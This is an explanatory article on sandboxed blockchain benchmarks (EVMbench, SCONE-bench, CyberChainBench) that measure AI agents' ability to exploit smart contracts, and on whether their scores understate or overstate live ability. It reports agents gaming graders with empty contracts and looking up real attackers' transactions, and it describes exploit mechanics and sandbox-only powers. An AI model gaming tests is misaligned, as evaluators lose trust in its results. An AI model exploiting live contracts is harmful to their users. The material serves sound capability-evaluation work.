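# How well sandboxed blockchains measure AI agents: cross-chain activity, timing and long network history

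## How blockchains work and how agents are tested on copies of them

A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers share and add to, with no central operator. Some blockchains also run programs, which hold more than $100 billion according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). AI agents (language models that can use software and work through a task over many steps) have become good at finding flaws in these programs, and people also let them trade and make payments on blockchains. Researchers mostly measure these abilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can send blockchain transactions without affecting a live chain. A live chain is a public blockchain where transactions move real assets and nobody can undo them.

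How well a sandbox score predicts an agent's performance on the live chain depends on which parts of the blockchain the sandbox reproduces. Most of the tests use Ethereum or chains that copy its design.

### Accounts, transactions and blocks

A blockchain's state at any moment consists of all its balances, program code and stored values. Only transactions change it. A transaction is an instruction from one account, signed with that account's private key, a secret number, to prove that it came from the owner. It can pay someone, put a new program on the chain, or call one already there. These programs are called smart contracts. A smart contract holds and moves assets by fixed rules and has a fixed address where anyone can call it. Programmers usually write contracts in the language Solidity and compile them to bytecode, the low-level form that goes on the chain.

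Blockchains record transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum divides time into twelve-second slots, according to *Blocks*, a page of its developer documentation. For each slot, the protocol picks one validator at random. Validators are computers whose owners have deposited 32 ether (Ethereum's currency), and they lose some or all of it for provable cheating. The chosen validator orders waiting transactions, executes them, works out the new state and sends the block to the other validators. They execute the transactions again and accept the block only if they arrive at the same state. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old block would alter every later block and everybody would notice.

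The order of transactions inside a block also matters. In the documentation's example, Alice has 3 ether and Bob has 0.5. Alice sends Bob 1 ether, and Bob then pays 1.2 ether into a contract. If the two transactions were swapped, Bob's would fail because he would not yet have enough ether.

Gas is the unit of computational effort on the chain, and a simple payment uses 21,000 units. For each unit, the sender pays a base fee, which the protocol sets, plus a tip to the validator. *Gas and fees*, from the same documentation, gives an example with a base fee of 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei, so the payment costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. The tip is in effect a bid for a place in the next block, and a transaction with a low tip may have to wait. The base fee follows demand, rising after full blocks and falling after empty ones, by at most 12.5% per block.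 If a contract stops a transaction midway, the transaction "reverts", which undoes its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas.

After a transaction is sent, it waits in the transaction pool, or mempool, until it is included in a block. Optimism's *Transaction pool*, part of the specification of a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, describes how a node checks that the transaction is valid and that the sender can pay, then broadcasts it to other nodes. Other people can therefore read a transaction before it takes effect. Some of them profit by getting their own transaction executed first, which is called front-running.

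Flash loans have no counterpart in ordinary finance. Aave, a lending service made of smart contracts, lets anyone borrow from its pools without collateral, as long as they repay the money and a fee before the same transaction ends. If they don't, the whole transaction reverts, as if the loan had never been made. The fee starts at 0.05%, so borrowing $10 million at that rate costs $5,000. An exploit is a transaction or series of transactions that uses a flaw in a contract to take assets from it. Many exploits briefly need a large sum, for instance to push a price out of line, and flash loans let attackers without much money of their own carry them out.

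### Same state, same transactions, same result

The Ethereum Virtual Machine, or EVM, is the environment that executes contract code, and every node on the network runs its own copy. *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, again from the developer documentation, expresses its job as a function:

Y(S, T) = S′

Here S is the old state, T is a set of valid transactions and S′ is the new state. The function is deterministic, so the same S and T always give the same S′. Validators rely on this when they check each other's blocks, and testers benefit from it too. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) say that blockchains are a natural platform for benchmarks because they are deterministic and let testers copy real deployments into isolated environments. Hardly any other system where software handles real money allows this; nobody can rerun a stock exchange from noon yesterday with one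 order changed, for example.

The formula leaves out facts about the block that contract code can read, such as the time, the base fee and a random value. A tester who wants an exact rerun has to reproduce those too. Y itself also changes when Ethereum upgrades. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the next upgrade had a date for Hoodi, a practice network, but none yet for the live one. One change in that upgrade sharply raises the gas cost of creating new state. A test that ran an old block under the new rules would charge the wrong amount of gas, and a transaction that once succeeded might run out of gas.

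A careful tester can get these details right. With the correct state, transactions, block values and rules, a sandbox executes a contract exactly as the live chain would, because it runs the same code. Most simulations, such as crash tests with dummies, only approximate what they model.

The doubts are about the inputs. Somebody has to choose S, and on the live chain T comes from thousands of strangers while in a sandbox it usually comes from one agent. Even the price of gas depends on this. A chain with a single user produces nearly empty blocks, and after ten empty blocks the fee formula leaves the base fee at about a quarter of where it began. (Gas is rarely what decides whether a theft pays, so this particular distortion is small.)

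### Clean local chains and forks

A harness is the software that sets up a sandbox, gives the agent its tools and scores the result. Harnesses for EVM chains commonly rely on Foundry, an open-source toolkit for smart contract developers, and its local Ethereum node, Anvil. Anvil is a program that behaves like a computer on the Ethereum network but runs entirely in one machine's memory.

Run on its own, Foundry's *Anvil* creates a clean local chain, a sandbox blockchain that starts empty and holds only the contracts the testers deploy. By default, it has ten accounts with 10,000 ether each. The testers deploy the contract they want to examine, put some money into it, and give the agent an account and a connection to the node. Real contracts often depend on others, such as an exchange or a source of prices, that don't exist on an empty chain, so the testers either deploy copies or write mock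 contracts, which are simplified stand-ins that accept the same calls. Anvil normally makes a new block as soon as a transaction arrives, which removes the twelve-second wait and therefore the queue.

A clean local chain gives testers control, because it needs no outside connection, costs almost nothing, and contains only objects they know. But the agent can also learn every object after a little reading, which makes the flaw easier to find. If the chain holds one lending contract, one token and one mock price source, the agent has only three places to look.

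A fork is a sandbox blockchain that starts from the recorded state of a live chain at one chosen block. (Ethereum developers also use the word for upgrades and for splits in the network, which are different things.) Going by Foundry's *Forking*, a test on a fork runs roughly like this:

1. The testers pick a live chain and a block, or even a single transaction within a block, and point Anvil at a remote node that can supply the state as it stood then.
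2. Anvil starts up at that block. It does not download the whole state, which would be enormous. When a transaction touches an account or a stored value that Anvil does not have yet, Anvil requests it from the remote node and saves it to disk for later runs.
3. The agent sends transactions, and Anvil adds its own blocks on top of the old one. All changes stay on the local machine.
4. The live chain carries on without the fork. Whatever happened there after the chosen block, the fork does not contain it.

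The fork also copies the live chain's ID number, which is used in transactions and signatures to distinguish one chain from another. The agent sees the live chain as it was at one instant, with its actual balances and exchange reserves, and many contracts that the test team has never examined. Relying on a remote node is inconvenient because the companies that run these nodes limit how many requests a user can send, and slow responses use up the agent's time if the test is timed.

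### Powers that exist only in a sandbox

Whoever controls an Anvil node can do things that nobody can do on Ethereum. Programs communicate with a node through standard requests called RPC methods, and Foundry's *RPC method reference* lists dozens of extra ones. Some set the balance of any account, replace a contract's code, overwrite its stored values, send transactions from an account without its private key, or fake the result of a signature check. Others change the clock, produce blocks on demand, or return the chain to an earlier snapshot.

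Developers use these features to test their contracts. In one example from Foundry, a contract releases 1,000 tokens over a year, and the test jumps 182 days ahead to check that about half of them are available. The same test tools can also hold forks of several chains at once.

An agent told to increase its balance in a benchmark could use these powers to set the balance directly, and its score would then reflect only its knowledge of Anvil's commands. OpenAI's harness for EVMbench therefore restricts unsafe RPC methods, and the team attacked its own environments to look for ways an agent might cheat the grader. Agents cheated the grader in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which at first gave 0.3 points to any exploit that compiled. They collected the points by submitting empty contracts, and the benchmark now gives points only to exploits that extract measurable value.

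Restrictions also have drawbacks. Without the clock commands, an agent has to wait out any delay in real time, which it mostly can't do within a time limit of half an hour or an hour.

### Three harnesses

EVMbench, from OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm, tests agents on finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. It draws on 117 flaws (Peng and colleagues report 120) from 40 audits, most of them open competitions in which outside reviewers search a project's code before or around its launch. For the exploit tasks, the harness deploys the vulnerable contracts on a clean local chain inside a software container without internet access, and the agent sends its transactions to that chain. For grading, the harness replays those transactions in order in a separate container and checks their effect on the chain, for example whether the money has moved. This prevents an agent from getting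 credit for a result that came from an accident in its own session and can't be reproduced.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers actually robbed between 2020 and 2025. The work was a joint project of the Anthropic Fellows program and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. For each contract, the harness forks the chain at a set block and gives the agent the source code and facts such as token balances. The agent has to find the flaw itself. It works from a command line with Foundry installed, plus a small program that finds the best route for trading one token into another. The harness then runs the agent's script and checks the agent's balance against a threshold of 0.1 ether (or the chain's equivalent coin), meant to stop agents from passing with trivial arbitrage. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that began with a stolen key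 or a deceived employee, so SCONE-bench tests only for flaws in code.

CyberChainBench also uses forks. For each task, its harness selects from seven tools that let agents fetch source code, read stored values at a past block, trace old transactions and test an exploit or a repair. In about a fifth of the cases, the source code is not public, so the agent has to work from decompiled bytecode, much as a real attacker would. The exploit task, however, tells the agent which function contains the flaw and what type of flaw it is, because Huang and colleagues wanted to measure exploit writing separately from the search for flaws. A network filter allows traffic to the AI model, block explorers (websites that display chain data) and nodes with historical state. It blocks everything else, including services that would let an agent reach a live exchange or a live transaction pool.

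| | EVMbench | SCONE-bench | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | OpenAI and Paradigm, February 2026 | Anthropic Fellows and MATS, December 2025 | Ohio State University and University of Washington, June 2026 |
| Starting state | Clean local chain | Fork at a set block | Fork at a set block |
| Material | 117 flaws from 40 audits | 405 robbed contracts on 3 chains | 541 past thefts on 9 chains |
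| What the agent has for an exploit | A local node with unsafe methods blocked | Source code, Foundry, 1,000,000 native tokens, 60 minutes | Type and location of the flaw, tools for past state and trial runs, 30 minutes |
| What counts | Replay produces the expected change on the chain | Balance rises by at least 0.1 native token | Profit as a share of the original attacker's, capped at 1 |

Percentages from different columns are not comparable. An agent that scores 50% on CyberChainBench's exploit task was shown the flaw in advance and captured, on average, half of what the original thief took. An agent that scores 50% on SCONE-bench had to find each flaw itself and made at least a small profit from half of the contracts.

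The two benchmarks that use forks also both draw on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection that reproduces past thefts as runnable tests. Each reproduction is a single test call, so nearly all of CyberChainBench's cases fit into one transaction. Attacks that unfold over several blocks or days rarely appear.

The same harness can use either a clean chain or a fork. Peng and colleagues kept EVMbench's harness and added forks for 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026. Each fork starts one block before the real attack, which is sensible because the flaw and the money are certain to be there. However, this also means that the real attack determines the target and the timing.

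### Why agents do not practise on the live chain

A successful exploit on a live chain is a theft, so Xiao and colleagues ran their agents' exploits only in simulators to avoid harming real people. Permission from a contract's developers would not be enough, because the money in a contract generally belongs to its users. With many kinds of software, someone can contain a failure or restore a backup, but Peng and colleagues point out that an exploited contract often loses its funds instantly and permanently.

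Even if testers used only their own money, they would get just one try on a live chain. The first run changes the state, so the next agent would find an emptied contract, different prices and perhaps other people who had noticed the first run. SCONE-bench compared ten models on 405 contracts and counted the best of eight attempts, for a total of 32,400 runs. Every run on the same contract started from an identical state, which no live chain can provide. Public practice networks such as Hoodi have real block times and other users, but their coins are worthless, so they lack the large sums and most of the competition found on the live chain.

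### Two directions of error

Sandboxes will therefore remain in use, but they differ from live chains in ways that can distort an agent's score. An optimistic error is a difference that makes the score higher than live performance would be, and a pessimistic error is one that makes it lower.

Capital can cause both kinds of error. SCONE-bench starts each agent with a million native tokens. If an exploit works only when the attacker ties up 50,000 ether for several blocks, the sandbox would count a success that most people could not repeat, because few attackers have that much and flash loans last for only one transaction. That is an optimistic error. On a clean local chain where the testers deployed no lender, an agent that finds a flaw requiring a large loan for one transaction would score zero because it has nowhere to borrow, though on Ethereum it could have used Aave. That is a pessimistic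 error, and there is no reason to expect it to cancel out the optimistic one.

OpenAI acknowledges three ways in which EVMbench's exploit mode differs from the live chain. The grader replays transactions in sequence, so "behaviors that depend on precise timing mechanics are out of scope." The chain is "a clean local Anvil instance rather than a fork of mainnet" (mainnet is the live Ethereum network), so EVMbench sometimes has to use mock contracts. It also currently supports "only single-chain environments."

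Forks address the second of these limits, the empty chain, at least for the moment they copy, but do little about the other two. SCONE-bench covers three chains and CyberChainBench nine, but each case still runs on one chain at a time, and the harness still controls the clock. OpenAI's list also omits other participants, who on a live chain can copy, outbid or block an agent's transactions.

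## The case that sandbox scores are a floor on what agents can do

If a sandbox understates what agents can do more than it overstates it, its scores are a floor, and agents could do at least as much on the live chain and probably more. Xiao and colleagues take this view of SCONE-bench, describing $4.6 million of simulated theft as "a concrete lower bound for the economic harm these capabilities could enable." The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the claim the same month in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025).

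Xiao and colleagues also call thefts from contracts a "concrete lower bound" on the economic impact of AI hacking in general. They reason that attacks on contracts and attacks on ordinary software need similar skills, such as tracing how a program runs and checking its edge cases. This wider claim depends on the narrower one about contracts and adds little to it, because whatever an agent can steal from contracts is already part of the damage it can do.

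### The argument

Suppose an agent's script gains 100 ether on a fork of block N. Contract execution is deterministic, so an attacker with the same starting funds would have gained the same 100 ether by sending those transactions to the live chain directly after block N, ahead of everyone else's.

The contracts in SCONE-bench were also real targets, and thieves got money out of them despite whatever defences they had. This matters because a flaw that works in a test may be useless in practice, for instance because the contract's owners would notice the attack and stop it.

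The sandbox also leaves out many opportunities, which can only add to the total. SCONE-bench contains only code flaws that somebody exploited and DeFiHackLabs recorded. Huang and colleagues list attacks missing from DeFiHackLabs' single-call reproductions: manipulating a project's governance votes, exploiting price feeds that lag by several blocks, and carrying out thefts that involve a waiting period. An agent might manage some of these too.

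Counting the best of eight attempts is reasonable because a thief could also run the agent eight times on a private fork and send only the script that worked. Once that script reaches the chain, no employee reviews the payment. Schneier believes "a human process is actually a security feature," and has long thought smart contracts a bad idea for this reason.

### The thefts of 2020 to 2025

Between them, the ten models that Xiao and colleagues tested produced working exploits for 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulation.

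Most of these thefts happened before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. People publish detailed accounts of thefts, so a model might remember how the attacker did it. Results from thefts after the cutoff are more useful. Xiao and colleagues used a cutoff of 1 June 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the other models, which left 34 contracts. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for at most $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June, for $3.7 million. A year earlier, agents could exploit only 2% of the contracts robbed after the cutoffs, for about $5,000.

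Two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 total roughly $370,000, an average of about $22,000 each.

FPC also shows why Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars to success rates. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from it and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also attacked many other contracts with the same flaw. A success rate would count the two runs as equal. However, the dollar figure seems to depend mainly on how much money the contract held on the day of the attack. Among 48 contracts robbed since January 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between code complexity and the amount stolen.

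An agent can also find the answer outside its training data. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the venture capital investor a16z crypto, describes an experiment on 20 past thefts from Ethereum. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services built from smart contracts.) All 20 involved price manipulation, where the attacker briefly pushes a price out of line and trades or borrows at the false value. GPT-5.4 wrote a profitable exploit for 10 of them, but the testers then found that it had looked up the real attacker's transaction on a block explorer and used it as a reference. Once they hid everything after the target block, it succeeded on 2. A fork alone doesn't prevent this, because the public records continue past the block where the fork stops.

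CyberChainBench independently supports the general picture. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million across 200 past thefts, at an average cost of $2.39 per case, though it was given the type and location of each flaw beforehand. Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on exploits from before 2025 and 38.8% on those from 2025 onwards, so memory may help somewhat without explaining most of the result. I would not give this comparison much weight, because Huang and colleagues count every theft since January 2025 as later than the models' training, while Xiao and colleagues give a cutoff of June 2025 for the older Opus 4.5.

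### Twelve thefts from 2026

The newest published SCONE-bench scores, from May 2026, are in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, succeeded on all 12 and took about $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Most of the difference came from contracts that few or no other models could exploit. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on Makina, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 succeeded on Truebit.

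The $35 million and the earlier $4.6 million come from different contracts, so the increase is not a measure of progress. For that, Cheng and colleagues compare models by release date. They find that simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, against every 1.1 months before it. (Xiao and colleagues had originally put the earlier figure at 1.3.)

Cheng and colleagues say the trend has not reached a plateau, but this set of contracts leaves little room for more growth. Mythos Preview has already exploited every one, so a better model could gain only by taking more from each contract. The trend could not continue for long on other contracts either. If the amount taken had kept doubling every 0.7 months after Mythos Preview's release in April 2026, it would have reached $100 billion by December, which is about OpenAI's estimate of all the money in smart contracts.

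*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the share of contracts exploited instead of dollars, so that one rich contract can't dominate the result. Mythos Preview scores 100%, but on only 12 contracts, while most of the other models' scores come from the full set of 405. A model that could exploit 78% of such contracts would still exploit all 12 about one time in twenty.

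Later models are stronger, but Anthropic has mostly reported other tests for them. Epoch AI notes that Mythos 5, released in June, is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Anthropic reported five tests of cyber skill for Claude Opus 5, but not SCONE-bench. Mythos 5.1 then matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. The $35 million result came from a model that is no longer the best, which is another reason to expect that agents can do more now.

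### A search through 2,849 contracts

An attacker does not start with a list of vulnerable contracts. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a profit from the 405 past thefts, because they had selected contracts already known to be vulnerable. To estimate one, they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on recent contracts without any known flaws, once per contract, on 3 October 2025. They narrowed down the candidates as follows:

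| Requirement, added to those above it | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Appeared on Binance Smart Chain between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has verified source code on the block explorer BscScan | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 of liquidity on decentralised exchanges | 2,849 |

Both agents found two new flaws, and their exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated rewards also credited tokens to whoever called it. Selling those tokens brought in about $2,500. The other contract collected trading fees for token creators, but anyone could claim the fees if a creator had not named a recipient.

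Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract. That is $1,738 for each flaw it found. The exploits took in $1,847 on average, leaving a profit of $109 each before an attacker's other expenses.

Xiao and colleagues consider their costs a rough upper bound, since an attacker could filter the contracts better. They also calculate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same budget as six months earlier, because newer Claude models needed fewer tokens per exploit. But they measured this saving on successful exploits, and most of the search cost came from contracts where the agents found nothing.

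Four days after the agents found the fee flaw, an attacker independently used it on the live chain and took about $1,000. This is the closest thing to a field test of these simulations. Subtracting the $2,500 from the simulated total leaves about $1,200 for this contract, so the simulation was not far off, although the balance may have changed in between.

Xiao and colleagues tried to contact the developers of the contract with the faulty calculator but got no answer. They began to organise a rescue with SEAL, a group that responds to attacks on crypto projects. Meanwhile, an anonymous outsider recovered all the funds at risk and returned them to their owners.

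The theft confirms that the fee flaw was real and that someone could use it to take money on the live chain. The rescue suggests the same about the other flaw, if the outsider used that flaw to get the funds out. But nobody ran the agents' own scripts on the live chain. Both contracts were also small, and a contract holding millions probably attracts more competition, so the close match on the fee contract is weak evidence about a target like FPC.

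### Skill and money

A sandbox score could be a floor on skill, meaning that the agent can build a working exploit, or on money, meaning that someone using the agent would take at least the simulated sum. The evidence for the floor on skill is much better.

One fair success is enough to show that an agent can do something. If it found the flaw itself, wrote the script and gained money under the chain's normal rules, it has the skill, even though a faster rival on the live chain might take the money first. Peng and colleagues recorded no successful exploits in 110 pairings of agents and recent thefts. That result casts doubt on how reliable agents are and how far their successes generalise, but it doesn't cancel out successes elsewhere.

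Scores can also understate skill. In a16z crypto's experiment, the agent identified the central flaw even when it failed to write a profitable exploit. Sometimes it had the right strategy but gave up because it underestimated the profit. When the testers lowered the profit needed for success from $10,000 to $100, the same agent persisted longer and succeeded more often.

A floor on money needs further assumptions. For one contract, an attacker's expected takings are roughly

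f × s × v

where f is the chance that the agent examines the contract while the flaw and the money are both there, s is the chance that a working exploit then succeeds on the live chain, and v is the amount it would take. The attacker also has to pay for the search. SCONE-bench in effect sets f and s to 1 for every exploit that works, since the harness gives the agent a vulnerable contract and no one else interferes. For these particular contracts, then, the simulated total is closer to a ceiling than a floor, unless more money was available at some other time.

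The value of f is hard to guess. At $1.22 per contract, an attacker could have searched all 23,500 traded tokens with public source code for under $30,000, far less than the $3.5 million from FPC. But the attacker also has to find a flaw before someone else exploits it. Resupply, a contract in the benchmark, lost $9.6 million about two and a half hours after it was deployed, so even a daily search could have missed it.

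Timing also changes how much an agent can earn with the same skill. The calculator flaw was worth about $2,500 in October, but Xiao and colleagues estimate that it could have yielded nearly $19,000, over seven times as much, in June, when the token had more liquidity.

The total also depends heavily on two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO. If the exploits of both had failed on the live chain, the agents would still have exploited 17 of the 34 later contracts, or 50% instead of 56%, but the total would have fallen from $4.6 million to about $370,000.

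Defenders of the lower bound can reply that the missing opportunities are worth more than all these losses. That may well be true, given how many kinds of theft SCONE-bench excludes, but nobody has measured it. The reply also depends on criminals being able to use the agents. Mythos Preview was not on general release when it took its $35 million, and Huang and colleagues used programmes for trusted users to turn off safety filters where they could in their main tests.

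Even a theft that would have worked does not necessarily add to the harm. Real attackers robbed all the contracts behind the $4.6 million and the $35 million, so if an agent had reached one of them a day earlier, the users might have lost much the same amount. In this work, only the search of 2,849 contracts was for money nobody had yet stolen, and it found $3,694.

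## The case that sandbox scores overstate live ability

The search through 2,849 contracts found about one flaw per 1,400 contracts, whereas every contract in a benchmark has at least one. Benchmark builders also choose flaws they understand, drop cases they can't reproduce, and check that somebody can pass the test. Nobody does this work for an attacker on a live chain, where a target may depend on a dozen other contracts and the route from the flaw to a profit may be long. If agents score well mainly because testers have removed such difficulties, their scores are a poor guide to what they would do outside the sandbox.

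Peng and colleagues argued in March 2026 that sandbox scores overstate live ability. Two of them work at Zhejiang University and the third at BlockSec, a blockchain security company. They reran EVMbench and then gave agents a harder test, in which every exploit attempt failed.

### The score in dispute

When EVMbench came out, its best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 72.2% on the exploit tasks. The best models had scored less than 20% when the project began, according to *EVMbench*, Paradigm's announcement of the benchmark (Yukseloglu, 2026). OpenAI's page now gives 71.0%, and the set has shrunk from 120 flaws to 117. The page doesn't explain either change, but the score seems to have fallen because one flaw that the agent had fully exploited was removed. The original exploit tasks covered 24 flaws worth one point each, so 72.2% is 17.33 points. Without that flaw, the agent would have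 16.33 points out of 23, which is 71.0%.

Each flaw counts for about four percentage points of the score because there are so few of them. An agent that drains only part of the target money gets partial credit.

The EVMbench team concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck," partly because hints raised GPT-5.2's score. It scored 62.5% without hints, 76.4% when the testers told it how the flaw worked, and 95.8% when they also gave it hints about the grading. If this held for real targets, an agent that found a flaw on a live chain could nearly always turn it into money. Peng and colleagues dispute this step from finding a flaw to profiting from it.

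### 110 attempts without a profit

The 22 thefts in the harder test all happened after the release of every model that Peng and colleagues used, so the models could not have read about them in training. Each theft resulted from a single flaw and caused a confirmed loss on a live chain.

Five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5, tried to exploit the flaws. For each theft, an agent got a fork, Foundry and up to six hours. The harness then replayed its transactions and counted a success only if the attacker ended with a net profit.

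None of the 110 attempts in the exploit test succeeded. In a separate detection test, Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 thefts that the graders could score, and GPT-5.3-Codex in 13 of 22. The agents in the exploit test spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions. Others knew too little about the outside contracts that the target relied on, or could not put the loans and other steps in a working order.

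The agent in a16z crypto's experiment also found flaws that it couldn't exploit. In one case it calculated the profit from each lending market separately and concluded that none would be profitable, but the real attacker had made money by combining them. In tests on real thefts, agents often find the flaw in a contract but fail to extract the money, which is evidence against the idea that discovery is the main obstacle.

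The effective sample is smaller than 110, because the five attempts on each contract share its difficulties. If the 22 thefts count as independent trials, zero successes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with at least one of the agents being able to exploit up to about 13% of such contracts. That range includes the 10% that a16z crypto measured after isolating its agent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that 22 thefts give limited statistical power, that they ran most configurations only once, and that they report no confidence intervals.

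### What changed between the two tests

The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* took the zero to suggest that even the best AI systems are far from carrying out real exploits. But Peng and colleagues changed many conditions at once:

| | EVMbench exploit tasks | The 22 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Clean local chain | Fork from one block before the theft |
| Code | Mostly entries in audit competitions | Contracts in live use |
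| Date | Mostly before August 2025 | After mid-February 2026 |
| Resources | Testers deploy and fund what the task needs | Agent looks up the state and obtains the tokens for the attack |
| Credit | Share of the target money drained | Net profit or nothing |
| Hints | None in the main runs | None |

Hints probably explain none of the fall from 72% to zero. Peng and colleagues list the lack of hints as one way their test was stricter, but The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* describes the 72% as the result of agents working entirely on their own, and reports the runs with hints separately.

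Part of the drop appeared before any of these changes. When Peng and colleagues reran the original EVMbench tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. Both scores are at least 22 points below the published one, even though the flaws and the kind of chain were the same. Sonnet 4.6 scored highest in the rerun, at 61.1%.

One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. They cite research in which models performed very differently through some third-party services than in their official versions, and say they can't rule this out for their own runs. Another possible reason is chance. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at its lowest reasoning setting, 16.7% at the next, and 29.2% at the highest. Peng and colleagues suggest the model may overthink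 simple exploits, but with one run per setting and only 24 points available, luck seems at least as likely.

The profit rule can't explain much either. Sonnet 4.6 fully completed 9 of the 16 EVMbench tasks (56%), so its score hardly depended on partial credit.

The remaining differences are the forked state, the more complex targets, the unseen data, and the need to obtain tokens. To separate their effects, someone would have to change one at a time, for example by placing EVMbench's own flaws on a fork next to thousands of unrelated contracts. Peng and colleagues accept that their stricter setting explains part of the gap and attribute the rest to a real limit on what agents can do.

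The agents' failure on the easy cases is also odd. In the detection test, all or nearly all of the agents found the flaw in six of the 22 thefts, and these flaws were mostly mistakes within a single function. The same generation of models could exploit similarly straightforward flaws on EVMbench. Something in the setup may have made success harder than it was for the original thief. Yukseloglu says every EVMbench task comes with an answer key that confirms it is solvable. Peng and colleagues chose only thefts that can be reproduced in isolation, but they don't report running the original attacks through their own grader. Doing so would show whether the harness could register a success at all.

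The test was also a sandbox, with no rivals and no market movement while the agent worked. The result therefore compares an easier sandbox with a harder one, and an agent's performance on a live chain could differ from its performance in either.

### Higher scores on other forks

Three months later, Huang and colleagues reported far better results on forks. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on exploitation and Opus 4.7 scored 42.3%, so forked state alone doesn't stop agents from succeeding.

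Newer models can't be the main reason the two tests' results differ, because Opus 4.6 took both tests using the same software, Claude Code. It scored 37.4% in CyberChainBench but exploited none of the 22 thefts in the other test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% and also exploited none.

Partial credit doesn't explain the difference either. Each theft adds at most 1 to the total, so Opus 4.6 must have made some profit on at least 75 of the 200 thefts to average 37.4%. If any profit had counted as full success, its score would have been at least as high.

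The validation tool probably helped. An agent could submit an exploit, see how much it earned, and try again as often as it liked within 30 minutes. Only its best attempt counted. Huang and colleagues found that agents typically took many steps without earning anything, got a small trial to work, then quickly scaled it up to the full amount. A tool that reports profit could also keep an agent from giving up too early, as GPT-5.4 did for a16z crypto. But Peng and colleagues' agents could also run their own trials on the fork, and they had twelve times as long.

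It is hard to say how much the agents gained from knowing the type and location of each flaw. In the best experiment on guidance, a16z crypto kept the model and the 20 thefts the same but added written advice drawn from those attacks, and successes rose from 2 to 14. However, that advice went well beyond naming a function, as it included general plans for several kinds of attack. The agent was already finding the flaws without the advice, so knowing their location alone would have helped it little.

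The type of theft may also matter. GPT-5.4 scored 43.3% in CyberChainBench, where price manipulation makes up less than a quarter of the full collection. It exploited only 10% of the a16z crypto cases, all of which were price manipulation. Peng and colleagues took thefts from a window of about three weeks, and their mix may have been harder than average.

SCONE-bench is harder to reconcile with the zero, because its agents got no hints about the flaw. With eight tries at each contract, the older Opus 4.5 exploited 65% of those that Xiao and colleagues dated after its knowledge cutoff. If the tries were independent, its average success rate on a single try was at least 12%. An agent with that average would fail on 22 different contracts in a row at most about 6% of the time. The extra tries therefore explain much of the contrast, though probably not all of it, and the starting money may explain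 some of the rest.

Whatever the reason for the zero, later models did better. In the simulations of Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 of the 2026 thefts it was given, again with eight tries at each.

### Memory as a rival explanation

Agents might also do well on EVMbench because their training data included the answers. About 36 of its 40 codebases come from competitions that ended before August 2025, and the organisers publish the reports. Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on data up to August 2025, so the training data for both models could include most of those reports.

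The smart contract auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) made the same criticism in its review of EVMbench. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a report during the test, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. EVMbench's files contain a marker that lets developers exclude them from future training data, but the original audit reports had been public long before the marker was added.

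Nobody has shown that the models recalled these flaws, and Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of it. Opus 4.6's detection score rose from 47.5% on EVMbench to 65% on the new thefts, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score at its high reasoning setting rose from 22.5% to 59.1%. Both scores should have dropped if the models were relying mostly on memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score did fall, from 37.5% to 30%. The two sets are not equally hard, since each theft has just one flaw to find and many of the EVMbench projects have several. Still, most of the agents could clearly detect a flaw without having read about it.

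CyberChainBench seems to offer a more direct test. Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% on thefts from before 2025 and 20.9% on later ones, while its exploit score fell by only about six points. Huang and colleagues reason that public accounts of a theft usually name the type of flaw and the faulty function, which is all the detection task requires, whereas an exploit requires new code that runs.

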